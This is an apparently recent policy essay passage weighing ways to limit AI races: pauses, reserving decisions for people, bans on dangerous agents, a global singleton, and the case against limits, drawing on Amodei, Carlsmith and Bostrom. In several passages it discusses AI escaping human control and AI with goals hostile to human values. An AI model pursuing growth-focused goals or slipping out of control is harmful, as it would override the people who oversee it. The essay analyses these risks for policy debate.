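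Governments have so far agreed to very little that would slow AI development. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. A few days earlier, after a summit with China, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue between the two countries. The channel could help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country may develop AI. According to Punto Informatico, a law may have better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, although Trump could veto it.

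Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead three of Anthropic's rivals, backed the September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Trump's answer makes sense if the prize is large and the danger small. Suppose the winner of the race gets 10, the loser gets nothing, and each country has an even chance. Racing is then worth 5 to each, more than the 3 each would get from a treaty. If there is also a 50% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, racing is worth only 2.5, and both should want the treaty. But if each government is convinced it has an 80% chance of winning, racing looks worth 4 despite the danger. Two governments could therefore keep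 racing because they misjudge the odds, even if neither wants to race for its own sake.

Amodei considers a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone stopped. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether he needs an agreement in order to stop or partly wants to race.

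Amodei also hopes that competition can reward caution. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In that case, a company that keeps to its values attracts talented staff and loses less ground than it seemed it would. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, and that its racing encourages others to race too.

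### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for alignment, better-run companies, more testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI models.

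Interpretability is a form of human understanding, but it is specialists' understanding of the models. It doesn't directly help a mathematician who has hundreds of AI-written proofs to read, or the historian, whose rivals can keep using the models they already have. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation, but he gives this much less space than safety work. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, complains that he never says who he would explain the models to once he understood them. She also quotes his admission that Anthropic still chooses what its own risk reports leave out.

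Two weeks would be too short for public deliberation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, so a 14-day wait would end before such a committee could meet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Few legislatures could pass an important law even in 90 days.

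Pacing therefore mostly helps people keep directing AI, by making a loss of control less likely. Slower development might also help people understand AI's work, but only if employers and universities used the extra time for that. The software company whose developers approved more and more changes without comment could at any point have given them time to read the changes, but it set a target for more output instead.

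### Work reserved for people

Another approach is to let AI improve but keep certain decisions for people. Some rules already do this. Human Go tournaments forbid players from using programs. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

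Reserving some decisions for people can protect things that slowing AI progress would not. If the law made every insurer have a person judge and explain each refusal, the managers would keep their rule and their skill at judging claims. Customers would wait longer for decisions and pay higher prices. All the insurers in a market would have to comply, including foreign ones that sell there.

Human review is hard to verify because a manager can sign an AI's refusal without reading it. An inspector could plant 50 refusals with obvious mistakes among the files a manager must approve. If the manager reads only one file in ten, she will catch about five of them. Such tests would need constant updating as AI's mistakes became harder to spot, and they measure attention better than they measure judgement.

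People will most easily keep a domain for themselves where nobody gains much by using AI in it. A Go player has little use for a tournament win that everyone knows a program earned. A general who expects an attack within minutes has a strong reason to let a machine decide, and so does a company whose foreign rivals already let machines decide. Carlsmith does not think that limiting competition enough to keep human labour economically important is the right path in the long run. He does not extend this view to every human decision, and people could give up most other work and still keep the choice of final goals for themselves.

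### Limits on which agents may exist

Carlsmith sees no good alternative to prevention when rivals don't want to slow down. People would have to forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or at least stop such agents from growing strong enough to matter.

Bostrom doubts a ban on dangerous kinds of agent could be enough. Minds that exist as software could use error-correcting codes to copy themselves almost perfectly, so accidental changes need not be a problem. But new kinds of agent also arise when minds learn, add abilities or combine parts in new ways. To prevent this, a society would have to forbid experiments and freeze its own organisation, becoming what Bostrom calls "fossilized". The ban would also come too late to stop people already willing to give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could. He still thinks narrower laws could help, such as laws against building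 powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Such a law would have to bind everyone able to build powerful AI, and inspectors would need a way to tell what an AI values, which nobody can yet do reliably. The law would also have to specify how much an AI may care about growth. Carlsmith agrees with a questioner at his talk that full locusts are unlikely to appear all at once. An AI company is more likely to build an AI that cares a little too much about growth, and then one that cares a little more.

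Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead propose a ban based on ability. According to Common Dreams, their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control. Inspectors can test abilities more easily than values. But they would have to recognise a system as uncontrollable before anyone had lost control of it, and developers would have a reason to build systems just below the limit.

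Governments could also allow dangerous agents but make it harder for them to outcompete others. Bostrom's example is taxing minds that hand over their thinking to outside programs and subsidizing minds that keep doing their own. He prefers this to a ban because people could still use outside programs where they help most.

In the gardening model, the government could tax the growers' returns at 5% and spend the money on public parks. The tax would match what the gardeners spend on gardens, so both groups would grow at the same rate and their shares would stay constant. But the country would grow 5% more slowly than a neighbour without the tax, and the neighbour would gain on it as the growers once gained on the gardeners.

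### A single authority

This is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently. If a country favours what its people value and grows more slowly as a result, the competition shifts from within the country to between countries, and it loses to the others. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could tax those who put growth first for as long as it liked.

A singleton could take forms other than a world government. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers, an extremely capable machine, a dictatorship, and a moral code that nearly everyone shares and that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could be small and interfere very little with most people's lives. It could allow experiments, because it could step in later if one threatened the basic rules. It could also tolerate some agents that care only about growth, since they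 might produce so much that everyone else ended up with more.

A singleton's rules would determine what it preserved. Everyone would have to obey them, including settlers in distant parts of space. Bostrom suggests giving every ship's crew or controlling AI a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. He also suggests delaying wide settlement until this works reliably. Closer to home, better surveillance and lie detection would make compliance easier to check, but they are also the tools a tyrant would need.

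Bostrom admits that a singleton would reduce some risks but could increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. He argues that a singleton might eventually be the only remedy, but he treats whether anyone should promote one today as a separate question.

### The case against limits

Whoever enforces limits on AI may be worse than the race itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would be able to shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that regulation aimed at the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Both Le Pogam, as the founder of a smaller AI company, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, have an interest in the matter.

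Carlsmith shares much of this worry, although he wants some limits on competition. Preventing new rivals reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He warns that people tend to imagine a perfect version of central control and then get something much worse. They might get full totalitarianism, or something like a guild that does its work badly and keeps out anyone who could do it better.

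A regime that protects human values has to decide which ones to protect, and it may decide too soon. If the great powers of 1800 had formed a singleton and protected their values from competition, they might well have protected slavery. Bostrom's singleton could allow moral change, but its first rulers would choose how much. Hanson fears that a single world culture can drift into serious error without any rival to correct it, and this concern would apply even more strongly to a singleton.

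Limits also give an advantage to those who ignore them. A company that waits 14 days with each model falls a little further behind rivals that don't wait, and if the cautious companies fall far enough behind, the least cautious ones will build the most powerful AI. Amodei would guard against this with export controls on advanced chips. But such controls slow only the countries they target, and give those countries another reason to distrust a treaty. An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a peaceful civilisation that had limited its own competition met aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that it would probably lose, but guessed that life is so rare that there may be no aliens to meet.

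Delay also makes people wait longer for whatever good AI can do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the same delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, evidently thinks an extra year or two would reduce the risk by more than that. Someone who considers extinction nearly impossible should oppose the delay. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out any values that people would lose or keep because of the delay.

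Most of these objections apply more strongly to a singleton than to narrow rules. A parliament can repeal a 60-day wait or a duty to explain refusals if the rule proves mistaken, but nobody outside a singleton could overrule it. Another questioner told Carlsmith that his conclusion sounded much like what liberal democracies have long done with capitalism, limiting competition in particular places and leaving it free elsewhere. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said that the true view is sometimes boring. But he thinks that stopping locusts would take a great deal of foresight and control, and he leaves open whether it is possible.
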